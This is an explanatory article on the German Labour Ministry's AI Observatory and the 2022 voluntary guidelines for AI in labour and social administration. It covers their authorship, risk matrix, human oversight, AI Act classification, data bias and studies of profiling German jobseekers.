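# The German Labour Ministry's AI Observatory and the guidelines for AI in labour and social administration

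## Who wrote the guidelines, and for which agencies

The *Selbstverpflichtende Leitlinien für den KI-Einsatz in der behördlichen Praxis* (roughly, "self-binding guidelines for the use of AI in the practice of public authorities") are a voluntary code for artificial intelligence in German job placement, pensions, accident insurance and related social services. The Netzwerk KI in der Arbeits- und Sozialverwaltung, a network of about twenty public authorities, wrote them. The Federal Ministry of Labour and Social Affairs (BMAS) started and funded the network through an in-house think tank, the Denkfabrik Digitale Arbeitsgesellschaft, or Policy Lab. The guidelines are dated October 2022 and were published that November, when the AI Act, the EU's binding law on AI, was still a draft. The BMAS also has an AI Observatory, which follows the effects of AI on work and society, but its role in the guidelines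 is less clear.

### The agencies and their reasons for wanting AI

The network uses "labour and social administration" to mean the federal agencies within the remit of the BMAS. The Federal Employment Agency (Bundesagentur für Arbeit, BA) places jobseekers and pays unemployment benefit. The German pension insurance pays pensions and funds rehabilitation. The Berufsgenossenschaften, accident insurers organised by industry, pay for treatment and compensation after accidents at work and inspect workplaces. In *Künstliche Intelligenz (KI) für eine leistungsfähige Arbeits- und Sozialverwaltung* (2025), the BMAS official Linda Wichman observes that nearly everyone in Germany deals with one of these bodies eventually, mostly at a difficult or unsettled time, such as after an accident, when they lose a job or when they stop working for good.

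*Den Einsatz Künstlicher Intelligenz in der öffentlichen Verwaltung partizipativ gestalten* (Wichman and Winkler, 2022) reports that about 715,000 people were on unemployment benefit in April 2022, and almost 3.6 million more were on basic income support for jobseekers. The BA handled some 9,600 applications for unemployment benefit a day. In 2020 the pension insurance received nearly 1.7 million new pension applications and more than 1.7 million for rehabilitation, and the accident insurers received reports of 760,000 accidents at work.

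A wrong decision in this system can leave a person without rent money or treatment. The files also hold some of the most sensitive data that any authority keeps, including illnesses, work histories, family circumstances and debts. In the network's view, both facts create a special responsibility.

The network argues for AI mainly because of staff shortages. Many federal and state offices already lack people. When the baby boomers retire, about ten million of them will apply for pensions, roughly six times the number of new applications in 2020, though the network doesn't say over what period. The offices that process these applications will lose staff to the same wave of retirements. AI was still marginal in these agencies in 2022, and the network gives two modest examples. The BA used it to recognise certificates of university enrolment, and BG ETEM, the accident insurer for the energy,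 textile, electrical and media industries, used it to find cases where it had a good chance of recovering its costs from a third party.

### The Policy Lab and the AI Observatory

In October 2018, the BMAS founded the Policy Lab (in English, the Policy Lab Digital, Work & Society) to combine the ordinary work of a ministry department with that of a think tank, from foresight and research to drafting laws. The Policy Lab set up the AI Observatory in March 2020 as part of the federal government's AI strategy. It scheduled the opening event for 3 March in Berlin, according to its invitation.

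The fullest official account of the Observatory's work is the Bundesregierung's *Denkfabrik Digitale Arbeitsgemeinschaft* (2025), the federal government's answer to a parliamentary question. The Observatory studies how AI affects productivity, the quality of work, skills and inequality. It also identifies where policymakers need to act and develops practical tools with companies, unions and researchers. *German AI Observatory*, a page by the European Commission's AI monitoring service, AI Watch, lists "AI in administration" among the Observatory's five fields of action.

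Two sources connect the Observatory with the guidelines. Wichman and Winkler write that the network "goes back to" the Observatory, and they were well placed to know, since Wichman headed the network and Winkler was a research fellow of the Policy Lab. The Bundesregierung lists the network's workshops among events that the Observatory held or took part in, without specifying which.

Neither source credits the Observatory with drafting anything. The guidelines list the network as author and the Policy Lab as its sponsor, and do not mention the Observatory. The Observatory did publish other work under its own name in the same year, Maham and Semenova's *KI-Indikatoren für das KI-Observatorium des BMAS* (April 2022), an analysis of the German debate about AI on Twitter. Most likely, the network grew out of the Observatory's programme and the Observatory had some role in the workshops. It is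 unclear whether its staff wrote any of the guidelines' text.

The Observatory continued to operate after the guidelines were drafted. The OECD's *Observatory for AI in Work and Society* (2025), an entry in a database of national AI initiatives, lists it as active in July 2025, and the government's answer that August described its work in the present tense. The latest evidence is weaker. In July 2026 Weidel and Chrupalla (2026), writing for the AfD parliamentary group, asked the government whether it monitors AI's effects on people entering the labour market, and cited the Observatory as an example of a body that might do so.

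### How the text came about

In spring 2021 the Policy Lab invited all 22 authorities in the ministry's remit to join a network on AI. The labour minister, Hubertus Heil, opened the network in May, according to the BMAS (2022). About forty experts took part, some from IT departments and others from units that had run AI projects or were considering them.

The members met in workshops called KI-Labs, at first only online, where they presented their own projects and outside speakers gave talks. Between workshops they held smaller working meetings, and they wrote the text together on a shared platform. They agreed on a set of values first and then chose four practical subjects themselves. Wichman and Winkler present this way of working as a deliberate departure from the habits of German administration, which they describe as hierarchical, divided by formal areas of responsibility and in places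 intolerant of error. The KI-Labs continued after publication, and the federal government counts 23 sessions up to June 2025.

iRights.Lab, a private think tank, coordinated the network for the ministry. Its role went beyond logistics. On the project page *Network AI in Labour and Social Administration*, iRights.Lab counts itself among those who wrote the guidelines. Some of its earlier work also found its way in. With the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a large private foundation, it had developed the Algo.Rules, a set of principles for designing algorithmic systems, and the network took an Algo.Rules handbook for public administration as one starting point for its questions on project planning.

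### Who belonged to the network

The printed member list has nineteen names, although the text gives the number of authorities as twenty. Eleven of the nineteen come from statutory accident insurance: the nine industrial Berufsgenossenschaften, the accident insurer for federal bodies and railways, and their umbrella association, the DGUV. The list also includes the BA and two pension insurers, the federal one (DRV Bund) and the one for miners, railway workers and seafarers. The remaining members are the social insurance for farmers, the artists' social insurance fund, the supervisory office for social security, the federal institute for occupational safety and health, and the BMAS.

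The ministry invited only authorities in its own remit, so the network does not include the municipal authorities that administer part of the welfare state. This matters most for basic income support, which reached five times as many people in April 2022 as unemployment benefit did. Jobcentres pay this support. The BA runs most of them jointly with a municipality, but about a hundred districts and cities run theirs alone, and none of these is a member. Social assistance is also municipal, and no authority on the list grants it, although the network cites applications for it in the first lines of its introduction.

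No trade union, welfare association or claimants' group is on the list either. Wichman and Winkler report that the outside speakers came from research and administration, and that the organisers picked them to suit the interests of the participating authorities. The government lists the German Trade Union Confederation (DGB) and the watchdog organisation AlgorithmWatch among the Observatory's partners, but that list covers all its projects since 2020 and does not link either organisation to the guidelines. The introduction to the guidelines cites a DGB paper on AI at work and an assessment tool that AlgorithmWatch built for the canton of Zurich, so the network knew their positions.

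The network set a higher standard for the agencies' own projects. It told the agencies to make participation as open as possible, allow for marginalised groups that lack time or money, and in some cases pay people for taking part.

### What "self-binding" means

The authorities promised to follow shared values when they plan, build and run AI systems, and gave themselves recommendations, guiding questions and checklists for doing so. A footnote on research systems describes the values as a binding framework "also" for research, which implies that the members regard them as binding on ordinary administration too. Most of the practical advice is worded less strictly, using "should" far more often than "must".

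The guidelines set no penalty for an agency that ignores its commitment to them, and they give citizens no right that they could enforce in court. A claimant who receives a wrong decision still has a statutory right to lodge a formal objection (Widerspruch), which makes the authority review its decision, and then to sue. To win, the claimant has to show that the agency broke the law, not just that it skipped a checklist. The network addressed the guidelines to the public as well as to project managers, staff councils and developers, so that people would know which principles the agencies had accepted and could publicly challenge an agency that departs from them.

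The network wrote the guidelines mainly for machine learning systems, which derive their rules from data, but it wants agencies to apply them to all algorithmic decision systems, including those that don't learn. This makes sense for benefits administration, where a conventional program with fixed rules can do as much damage as a trained model. For experimental research systems, the research institute tests how far it can apply the practical advice, but the values apply without exception.

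### The values and the practical chapters

The network settled on seven headings, which it calls pairs of values.

| Pair of values | What it asks of an agency |
|---|---|
| Human-centredness and the common good | Start from the needs of citizens and staff; make systems accessible to people with disabilities |
| Fairness and non-discrimination | Prevent discriminatory effects; keep hearings and other procedural protections |
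| Explainability and transparency | Let people understand and question results; tell citizens when AI helped to prepare a decision |
| Privacy and protection of personality | Use data only for its original purpose, as a rule; reject systems that could serve to monitor staff |
| Security and robustness | Guard against attack and manipulated data; make results reliable; plan for failures |
| Ability to intervene and responsibility | Keep systems adjustable and easy to switch off; assign clear responsibility; leave the final decision to a human |
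| Ecological sustainability and saving resources | Prefer energy-efficient systems and use public purchasing power to promote them |

The network drew the values in the guidelines from six existing documents: the ethics guidelines of the European Commission's expert group on AI, the report of Germany's Data Ethics Commission, the final report of the Bundestag's study commission on AI, the federal AI strategy, a declaration by the German data protection authorities and the OECD's recommendations. The network does not claim much originality. Its own contribution was to adapt these values to benefit offices, as in the clause on monitoring staff and the warning that reliability matters most where a system helps to judge whether someone qualifies for a benefit.

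The four practical chapters that follow cover starting a project, assessing its consequences and risks, securing data quality and avoiding bias, and making systems transparent and explainable. The main lesson of the chapter on starting a project is to begin with the problem, without settling on a technology in advance. If people wait too long for a benefit, the goal should be to get it to them sooner, rather than to make caseworkers type faster. The agency should also check whether the existing procedure is any good before automating it, since automation would not fix a bad one.

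The network postponed several subjects: the skills that staff need and how to teach them, staffing levels, data protection in depth, and how the guidelines relate to the cost-benefit assessments that authorities carry out. The largest gap is the one on skills and training. Under the heading of intervention, the network warns of automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's suggestion too much, and concludes that officials must be able to form an informed view of each result. Officials need training to do this, but the first version of the guidelines does not cover it in any detail.

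### Two laws on automated decisions

Two laws already governed how far an agency could let a computer decide. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a pension plainly has such an effect. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards. Stricter conditions apply to health data and other especially sensitive data, which pension and accident insurers use constantly.

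The third exception matters most for public authorities, and section 31a of Book X of the German Social Code is the kind of national law it covers. The section allows an authority to issue an administrative decision entirely by automatic means if nothing in the individual case gives reason for an official to handle it. An authority that does so must also take account of relevant facts that the person has stated and the automatic procedure would miss. Unlike the parallel rule for general administration, section 31a does not require a specific legal permission or exclude decisions in which the authority has discretion.

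The network's principle that a human always makes the final decision is stricter than these provisions. The network writes that the GDPR already grants a binding right to a final human decision, but does not mention the exceptions in Article 22. Under section 31a, a benefit notice can be lawful even if no official has looked at it. Such a notice would still break the principle as worded, unless an official's review after the citizen objects counts as the final human decision.

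## How the guidelines rate risk and secure human oversight

An agency that follows the guidelines estimates the risk of an AI system during planning. It repeats the estimate if there are complaints or errors, or if the system or its use changes. The network suggests using the criticality matrix for this. The chart's horizontal axis shows how much harm the system could do, and its vertical axis shows how dependent people are on it. The most critical systems belong in the top right corner.

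The computer scientists Katharina Zweig and Tobias Krafft designed the original for consumer protection. It plots potential harm against how easily a person can get a second assessment (Zweig and Krafft 2019). They rated an online shop's product recommendations as harmless, because a bad suggestion does little harm and the customer can go elsewhere. Public authorities are mostly monopolies, so people usually can't go elsewhere, but Zweig and Krafft argue that a right to object can partly replace this protection. For instance, some German states already checked income tax returns automatically, but a taxpayer who objected could have an official reassess the case.

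### Potential for harm

To place a system on the harm axis, the agency imagines a wrong decision and traces its consequences. It assumes a plausible worst case and ignores how likely that case is. This departs from the common definition of risk as severity multiplied by probability, and the later steps don't account for probability either. A system that errs once in a hundred thousand cases can therefore get the same rating as one that errs once in ten. One argument for this approach is that nobody knows a system's error rate during planning. The drawback is that greater accuracy does little to improve a rating.

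To assess the risk to individuals, the agency works out who could be harmed, how many people that is and which of their interests are at stake. The network counts claimants, the agency's own staff, companies and associations among those who could be harmed. It highlights free choice of occupation and training, physical integrity, control over one's own data and equal treatment. The agency then judges the severity of the harm in words, without a score. It considers the size of a payment or the importance of a service such as rehabilitation, and the circumstances of the person who would lose it.

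Harm to society counts separately from harm to individuals. An error might weaken trust in official information, or damage elections, the rule of law or the environment. Zweig and Krafft explain that this needs its own question because the harm to society can exceed the sum of the harms to individuals. A false news story on a social network takes up a few seconds of each reader's time, but many such stories can make citizens lose trust in their democracy.

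The network illustrates individual harm with a system for paying benefits. The system is more critical if €1,000 is at stake rather than €100, or if an error affects 500 people rather than 50. It is also more critical if the claimants are poor or if they and their families live on the payment. Each comparison changes only one factor, whereas real systems differ in several. An error that costs 500 people €100 each and one that costs 50 people €1,000 each both total €50,000, and the guidelines contain no rule for ranking them. The network concedes that the hard part in practice is reliably estimating whom an error would affect and how badly.

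### Dependence on the system

Dependence has three components: whether people can avoid the system, how far humans check its results, and whether anyone can correct its errors.

The agency considers whether its staff and citizens can avoid using the AI system. Staff are less dependent on it if they can do the work without it or replace it with another system. Citizens are less dependent if they can turn to a different authority or apply by a route without AI. For most social benefits, only one authority is responsible, so citizens' ability to avoid the system depends largely on whether a route without AI exists and how easy it is to use.

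The guidelines rate a system as more critical the less humans check its results. A fully automated decision gets the highest possible rating on this criterion.

A legal right to object helps correct mistakes only if people know about it and can cope with the procedure. Someone who does not know that AI was involved has little reason to look for its mistakes. The agency should also ask how thorough its reviews are, how long they take and what happens to claimants in the meantime, since someone who wins an objection may still have gone months without money for rent.

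The network illustrates dependence with a system that checks whether applications are complete. The software could stay the same throughout the example, but its place in the procedure changes.

| How the agency uses the check | Dependence |
|---|---|
| Applicants see a warning while they fill in the online form | Low: they notice it at once and can correct the form |
| The form goes through only if the system approves it | Slightly higher: applicants can no longer avoid the system |
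| Staff receive the warning and must check it before they ask for missing documents | Higher: the system now has a small role in the decision |
| The system sorts out incomplete applications and sends a standard letter, with hardly any human check | Higher still |
| The system rejects applications on its own, and people cannot easily apply again | Much higher |

Dependence also rises if staff lack the time or skill to check the result, or must justify a thorough check to their superiors. The network uses this example only for the vertical axis, but the potential for harm grows as well, because a mistaken rejection can delay a benefit by weeks, while a mistaken warning takes up a few minutes of an applicant's time.

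### An illustration: ranking jobseekers for training

In an invented example, an employment office has 40 places on a retraining course and 200 eligible jobseekers. A tool ranks the jobseekers by their predicted chance of finding work after the course. A caseworker reads the files of the top 60 and picks 40 people.

In a plausible worst case, the tool ranks older applicants or single parents too low, and people who would have benefited most stay unemployed. Nobody directly loses a payment, but the potential for harm is still fairly high because the error affects free choice of occupation and equal treatment, and it could affect many of the 160 people who miss out.

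Dependence is harder to judge. The office could go back to choosing by hand, which lowers it, but the jobseekers are more dependent because they have no other office to turn to. Objecting may not help much either, since someone who never received an offer may have no formal decision to object to, and the course may be full before a review ends.

The answer depends most on human control. The network points out that when a tool pre-sorts cases by ranking them, both the cases it puts forward and the cases it leaves behind need checking. The caseworker controls the first group well, having read all 60 files in full. Nobody has looked at the other 140, so the tool has in effect decided those cases. The system therefore belongs towards the top right of the chart, although a human formally made every selection.

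The network describes a middle course in which staff examine every proposed case in full and a sample of the rest. Suppose the tool has wrongly ranked 14 of the 140 cases it did not propose too low, and the caseworker reads 20 of those 140 files at random. On average she finds two of the errors, with about a 10% chance of finding none. The sample is a good way to discover a problem with the tool, but it helps the other twelve people only if the office then goes back through the remaining files. Reading all 200 files would give the office what the network calls maximum human control.

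### What counts as human control

For decision support, the network wants agencies to check whether human control works in practice. Caseworkers need enough information, time and competence to examine a result. If they lack these and regularly approve results without examining them, the network rates human control as minimal, whatever the official procedure. The agency should also consider what happens to a caseworker who rejects the system's suggestion. A caseworker who has to write a justification only when disagreeing has an incentive to accept the suggestion.

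The network suggests some countermeasures. A system can give the caseworker several indicators that they have to work with, instead of a single recommendation to confirm. It can also show how likely a result is to be wrong and give staff access to the underlying documents. After a formal objection, a human should examine the individual case afresh without the AI system, because running the same process again would only reproduce the error.

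These precautions are a response to automation bias. Zweig and Krafft expect officials to follow a system more and more over time, because it relieves them of responsibility. They add that this can benefit the people affected by the decisions. For example, a bank employee who turns down customers at the slightest risk may lend to them if the system approves, since a default is then less of a personal failure.

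Evidence from employment services abroad is mixed on whether staff follow an automated system's output. In 2014 Poland introduced a system that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the kinds of help they could get. Staff could change the profile but did so in fewer than one in a hundred cases, according to *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015) by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. In *Targeting Labour Market Programmes* (2009), a randomised experiment in Swiss employment offices, Behncke, Frölich and Lechner gave a random half of the caseworkers in the pilot offices a system that predicted how well each available programme would work for a jobseeker and suggested the best one. The caseworkers had full discretion over the final choice and largely ignored the system.

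The difference may lie in the default, since the computer's result in Poland stood unless an official changed it, whereas the suggestion in Switzerland had no effect unless a caseworker acted on it. The two systems are quite different, so this is only a plausible explanation, but it fits the network's view that the surrounding procedure matters as much as the software.

A low override rate also doesn't prove that control has failed. If a system is nearly always right, staff should nearly always agree with it. Zweig and Krafft mention COMPAS, a risk tool used in the American justice system, which was wrong about 80% of the offenders it rated a high risk for violent reoffending. Officials who accepted such predictions 99 times out of 100 would mostly be passing on errors. An agency would have to compare its caseworkers' overrides with the system's mistakes to know whether they exercise real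 control. The network does not ask for this comparison in its chapter on risk.

### Does a human always decide?

The guidelines are inconsistent about fully automated decisions. The network holds that a human always makes the final decision, but its chapter on risk treats full automation as one end of a scale. The network even accepts in a footnote that a fully automated system may not be critical overall if its decisions hardly matter, errors cause practically no harm and corrections are easy.

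According to the footnote, some systems that an agency should never use are acceptable. This undermines the argument that the matrix includes such systems only because a diagnostic tool has to be able to rate them. If the review after an objection counted as the human decision, claimants would bear the burden of noticing the error and objecting before any official looked at their case.

The footnote's position is probably more sensible. Little is gained if an official has to confirm that a form has arrived, or approve a routine request that the agency grants in full. A principle that reserved refusals and cuts for humans would have removed most of the conflict while still protecting claimants where they need it. As the text stands, a project manager deciding whether to automate a minor decision can find support for either answer.

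### Ratings without thresholds

The matrix's axes run from low to high, but it has no marked zones, and the guidelines do not define where a system becomes critical. The network writes that requirements tend to rise with risk, but that no complete account of the necessary measures exists yet. The one firm requirement is that agencies review critical systems regularly, even without a specific reason. Because the guidelines set neither a threshold nor a review interval, agencies can largely decide for themselves which systems to review and how often.

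Zweig and Krafft's original chart was much more definite. They divided it into five classes, each of which includes the duties of the classes below it.

| Class | Consequence in the original matrix |
|---|---|
| 0 | No standing duties; tests only if someone suspects harm |
| 1 | The operator describes the system's role in the decision and lets outsiders test its outputs |
| 2 | The operator fully describes the input data, and others can verify its claims about quality |
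| 3 | Experts can trace and verify all information about the system |
| 4 | No use of learning systems, unless there is a provable and sufficiently large overall benefit |

The network adopted the axes but left out the classes, and therefore also the point at which an agency should normally abandon a project.

There is a reasonable case for this choice. The members range from the BA to the small artists' social insurance fund, and a rule that suits one may make no sense for another. A threshold in euros would be misleading, because a loss of €100 is trivial to some people and a week's food to others. Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Kritikalität von KI-Systemen*, a paper from a German expert network on AI, likewise ties criticality to the context of use and presents it as a way to balance openness to innovation with protection. Zweig and Krafft themselves warn that excessive transparency costs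 would hold back innovation. The EU was also still negotiating the AI Act, and fixed classes might soon have clashed with it.

The weakness is that the agency that wants a system also rates it. Zweig and Krafft knew that people with different viewpoints would place the same system at different points in the matrix, so they proposed a workshop in which all the important parties would agree on its position. The network recommends broad participation in AI projects generally, but its instructions for the matrix do not include such a workshop. Adding one would have made the ratings more credible without imposing any threshold.

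### How the AI Act classes the same systems

Under the AI Act, by contrast, a system generally counts as high-risk if its intended use is listed in Annex III, regardless of how the agency itself rates the harm. The network acknowledged that its matrix must stay within this framework, so a low rating cannot exempt an agency from the law.

The decisive entry for benefits is point 5(a), in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. It covers systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential assistance benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. In *Recital 58*, on the same site, the lawmakers reason that people who need support after an industrial accident, in old age or after losing a job typically depend on it and are in a weak position relative to the authority. The network counts this dependence as part of the potential for harm and uses its vertical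 axis only for dependence on the AI system.

Point 4, on employment, as reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*, covers systems for recruiting and selecting people, including those that target job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates. It also covers systems that allocate tasks according to personal traits, monitor performance, or affect promotion, dismissal and other terms of work. These rules also apply to the agencies as employers.

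Article 6(3) exempts some listed systems from the high-risk class, for example those that perform only a narrow procedural task. A simple completeness check might qualify. The exemption never applies to systems that profile people.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) cover these entries in detail. The Commission's published examples of systems outside point 5(a) include one that only determines which official should handle an application, and one that uses anonymised data to match people with suitable support services and pre-fill their applications.

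The invented training tool is harder to classify. It ranks people who are already eligible, so it may not assess eligibility at all, but it does influence who receives a service. Under point 4, the European Commission treats a firm's system for recruiting apprentices as high-risk because an apprenticeship is a job, which a retraining course usually is not. Point 3 of the annex, on education, also covers systems that determine access to vocational training institutions. An agency would be wise to treat the tool as high-risk, but its legal classification depends on details of the course and the procedure. The matrix has an advantage here because it would flag the 140 unread files under any classification.

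For high-risk systems, the AI Act turns much of the network's advice on oversight into duties. Under Article 14, the provider that develops a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output and stop the system. Under Article 26, the deployer, here the agency, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. The network's standard is stricter on two points, since neither article requires a human to take every final decision or to carry out a fresh review after an objection.

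These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, mainly because technical standards and national supervisory bodies were not ready. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin.

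The amendment also weakened a duty that already applies to AI systems of every risk level. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they have to take measures to support such knowledge, without guaranteeing any particular level. Article 26 still sets a stricter requirement for high-risk systems, whose overseers must be competent and trained, but agencies have more time to meet it for older systems. An agency that introduces a benefits system before 2 December 2027 and makes no significant changes to its design has until 2 August 2030 to comply.

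## How the guidelines deal with discrimination and explain decisions

An unfair AI system can do more damage than an unfair official, because it influences every case that passes through it. The network adds that once an agency finds and corrects the fault, all later decisions improve. Its advice on preventing discrimination is mostly about data.

### Four steps towards good data

The agency first decides what problem the system should solve and what data this requires. The guidelines list a dozen qualities of good data, such as being current, complete, representative and machine-readable, and the agency picks those that matter for its purpose. A system that looks for trends needs records going back many years, while one that reads case files mainly needs text that a computer can process without errors.

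Next, the agency reviews the data it can get. This usually comes from its own case-handling software, but partner organisations, official statistics and commercial suppliers may also provide useful data. The less the agency knows about a source, the more thoroughly it should check that source.

To prepare the data, staff merge the sources, compare them with the agreed standard, and correct, fill in or remove faulty entries. Typical faults are typing errors, empty columns and mixed units. If the data contain too few women, for example, staff can add artificial records that resemble the real ones. The network warns that they must then make sure the whole dataset is still representative.

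The last step is to find and prevent bias. The agency should train its staff, bring in its equality office where useful and keep checking the system after its launch. At the start, the agency often doesn't know the make-up of the population concerned, so it can't tell whether its data are skewed. If bias comes to light later, the agency also has to examine whether its earlier decisions are unlawful and whether to withdraw them.

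### Distorted records and accurate ones

The network uses "bias" for two problems. Data can misrepresent reality, or they can describe it correctly and so pass on existing discrimination.

Its example of the first problem comes from accident insurance. An insurer compared the number of recognised occupational diseases per employee in two industries and found far more in the chemical industry than in the leather industry. But company doctors regularly examined chemical workers and not leather workers, so many of the leather workers' illnesses were never detected. The network gives no figures, so the following numbers are invented. They assume that both industries are equally dangerous.

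| | Chemical industry | Leather industry |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| True cases of disease | 500 | 500 |
| Share of cases that doctors detect | 80% | 30% |
| Recorded cases | 400 | 150 |
| Recorded cases per 1,000 employees | 4.0 | 1.5 |

In these records, chemical work looks almost three times as dangerous as leather work, so a system that used them to plan workplace inspections would send inspectors mainly to chemical plants. Cleaning the data would not help, because all 550 records are correct and the error comes from the 450 cases that nobody recorded. The insurer needs outside information to find those cases. For instance, it could examine a random sample of leather workers. If this showed that doctors detect only 30% of cases, the insurer could divide the 150 recorded cases by 0.3 to get the true figure of 500.

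Better records do not solve the second problem. Suppose employers tend to reject applicants with foreign names. These applicants then stay unemployed for longer, so a model trained on accurate records will predict that they have poor prospects. If the agency reserves training for people with good prospects, the same discrimination harms these applicants a second time, but they benefit from the prediction if the agency helps those with the worst prospects first.

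### Why deleting a trait can fail

The network advises agencies to leave traits such as sex out of the training data if they are irrelevant to the task. But it concludes that a trait can still affect the results after it has been left out. It cites a recruiting tool at Amazon that strongly favoured men although its training data did not state anyone's sex. Other details in the CVs were so closely correlated with sex that the tool could in effect infer it. In a jobseeker's file, part-time work or the industry of the last job could have the same effect.

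The guidelines do not mention that deleting data on a trait such as sex also prevents an agency from comparing the system's results for men and women. The agency would do better to keep the data out of the model but available for tests, as far as data protection law allows.

The guidelines forbid discriminatory effects but set no measure of fairness and no limit on errors. Each agency has to decide whether fairness means selecting people from each group at the same rate or making mistakes about each group at the same rate, and the two can conflict. If 15% of one group and 12% of another will still be out of work in a year, a prediction with no mistakes would select 15% of the first group and 12% of the second.

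### A test with German jobseekers

German research on long-term unemployment shows how much depends on such choices. Kern, Bach and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, built models to predict which newly unemployed people would stay out of work for more than a year. They used a 2% random sample of administrative labour market records from the BA's research centre, with 643,690 spells of unemployment from 2010 to 2016. About 15% of these lasted more than a year. The records leave out civil servants and the self-employed but are otherwise of high quality, because the pension insurance uses them to calculate pensions.

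The BA did not use these research models. Its caseworkers estimate a jobseeker's chances themselves. They also used to sort people into six profiles, which the BA dropped in 2016 and 2017 while keeping the individual estimates. Kern and colleagues report that statistical profiling played only a very small part. Researchers have since built similar models from the same kind of records, for example in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) and *Performative Learning Theory* (2026). *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026), which uses records up to 2021, still describes its profiling system as hypothetical.

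The 2021 models used 157 variables, including age, education, past wages and earlier spells on benefit, but not sex or nationality. The researchers compared ordinary logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors, with a penalised version that shrinks the less useful weights. They also tried random forests and gradient boosting, which combine many decision trees. They trained the models on data from 2010 to 2015 and tested them on 89,710 spells from 2016.

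Gradient boosting did best. It ranked a randomly chosen long-term case above a randomly chosen other case 77% of the time. When it flagged the riskiest 10% of spells, 37% of its flags were correct, and it caught 29% of all long-term cases. Flagging the riskiest 25% caught 58% of long-term cases, but only 30% of the flags were correct.

An error limit based on overall accuracy would have been useless here. With the 10% cut-off, the model classified 84.7% of the spells correctly, which is less than the 87.2% that would have been correct under a rule predicting that nobody would become long-term unemployed.

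To judge fairness, Kern and colleagues assumed that the employment service would offer support to everyone the model selected. They measured the statistical parity difference, the gap between two groups' chances of selection. Besides the two high-risk cut-offs, they tested a policy of supporting the middle half of the risk range, because Austria had reportedly planned to focus support on people with middling prospects. The table gives the results for gradient boosting in percentage points.

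| | Non-Germans compared with Germans | Women compared with men |
|---|---|---|
| Actual long-term unemployment | −2 | +1 |
| Selected: riskiest 10% | −6 | +3 |
| Selected: riskiest 25% | −12 | +7 |
| Selected: middle 50% | +23 | −3 |

With the 10% cut-off, non-German jobseekers were about half as likely as Germans to be selected, although they became long-term unemployed almost as often. Under the policy for the middle group, non-Germans were much more likely than Germans to be selected. The gaps were smaller among people with a high school diploma but did not disappear. Training the model only on data from 2015, in the hope of excluding older discrimination, made little difference.

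*When Small Decisions Have Big Impact* (Kern, Bach and colleagues, 2024), a later study by the same team, tested the models on two separate years, with and without sex and nationality among the variables. Predictions were about as accurate for women as for jobseekers overall but less accurate for non-Germans, especially men. Under both high-risk policies, the models more often missed non-Germans who did become long-term unemployed. The decisions that mattered most were which model to use and whom to support.

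A difference between groups is not always a fault. Kern and colleagues point out that German law requires employment support to improve women's chances in particular, so an agency might accept a model that selects women more often. The studies also do not show that caseworkers are fairer than the models, because the researchers could not reconstruct the caseworkers' assessments from the records to make the comparison.

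An agency could follow all four of the guidelines' data steps and still get results like these. The records were good and the 2021 models did not contain the protected traits, yet the gap between Germans and non-Germans reversed depending on who was selected for support. The network writes that agencies must consider how a system fits into their work, but its checklist on bias has no question about cut-offs. The network could have asked agencies to publish selection and error rates for each group under several cut-offs, without tying them to a single definition of fairness. One tool available for this was IBM's open-source toolkit AI Fairness 360, which the guidelines mention in a footnote and Kern and colleagues used for their study.

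### What citizens learn about a system

Citizens can question a system only if they know about it. The network wants agencies to label systems that people deal with directly, such as chatbots and assistants for filling in forms. If an agency used AI to help prepare a decision, the decision letter should contain a notice. For uses unrelated to individual applications, such as predicting when a server will overload, information on a central website is enough. The website can also describe the agency's other systems in more detail.

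These channels do not reach everyone. In the invented example of the retraining course, the 140 jobseekers whose files nobody reads may never get a letter that could include the notice, so they would learn about the tool only if they came across it on the website.

### Explaining a model and explaining a decision

A notice that AI played a part in a decision does not explain how. The network distinguishes between explaining a model as a whole and explaining a single result. An explanation of the model covers its purpose, its main criteria and their weight, its limits and its past error rates. This helps staff councils or courts examine the system, but a claimant can rarely learn from it why her own application failed. For that, she needs to know which factors decided her case. The network thinks this is often enough for citizens, whereas developers and caseworkers need more detail to spot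 errors. An explanation of a single case must also protect other people's data, such as that of rival job applicants.

Some models are easy to follow without extra tools. A caseworker can trace each step in a small decision tree from the facts to the result. The inner workings of a neural network are not intuitive to anyone, even if the agency discloses them in full. If both kinds are equally suitable for a task, the agency should choose the simpler one.

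The guidelines do not define "equally suitable", and the jobseeker studies show why this matters. Penalised regression ranked pairs of cases correctly 76% of the time, compared with 77% for gradient boosting, which is harder to interpret. With the 10% cut-off, however, penalised regression found about 200 fewer long-term cases in the test year, or roughly 10,000 nationwide, since the data were a 2% sample. In the 2024 study by Kern and colleagues, ordinary logistic regression showed the sharpest drop in accuracy for particular groups, so an agency that prefers a simple model should also check its results group by group.

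For complex models, the network recommends prototypes, which are typical cases for comparison, or counterfactual explanations. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change in the inputs that would have altered the result. A hypothetical system that checks applications might flag one as incomplete and report that it would have passed with a payslip for March. The applicant would then know what to submit without having to understand the model. Counterfactuals are less useful when the change is impossible, such as being ten years younger, though this could alert the applicant to possible discrimination. They also do not show whether the rule behind the result is lawful.

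Because a correct explanation can still be incomprehensible to its reader, the network asks agencies to test explanations with the people who will use them, before launch and during operation. It suggests repeating the tests after significant changes to the system.

### The gap in the GDPR

The GDPR requires organisations to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The network interpreted this requirement as covering only fully automated decisions and called that a substantial gap. Because of automation bias, a system's suggestion to an official can affect a citizen almost as much as a fully automated decision. The network therefore wanted agencies to explain decision support too.

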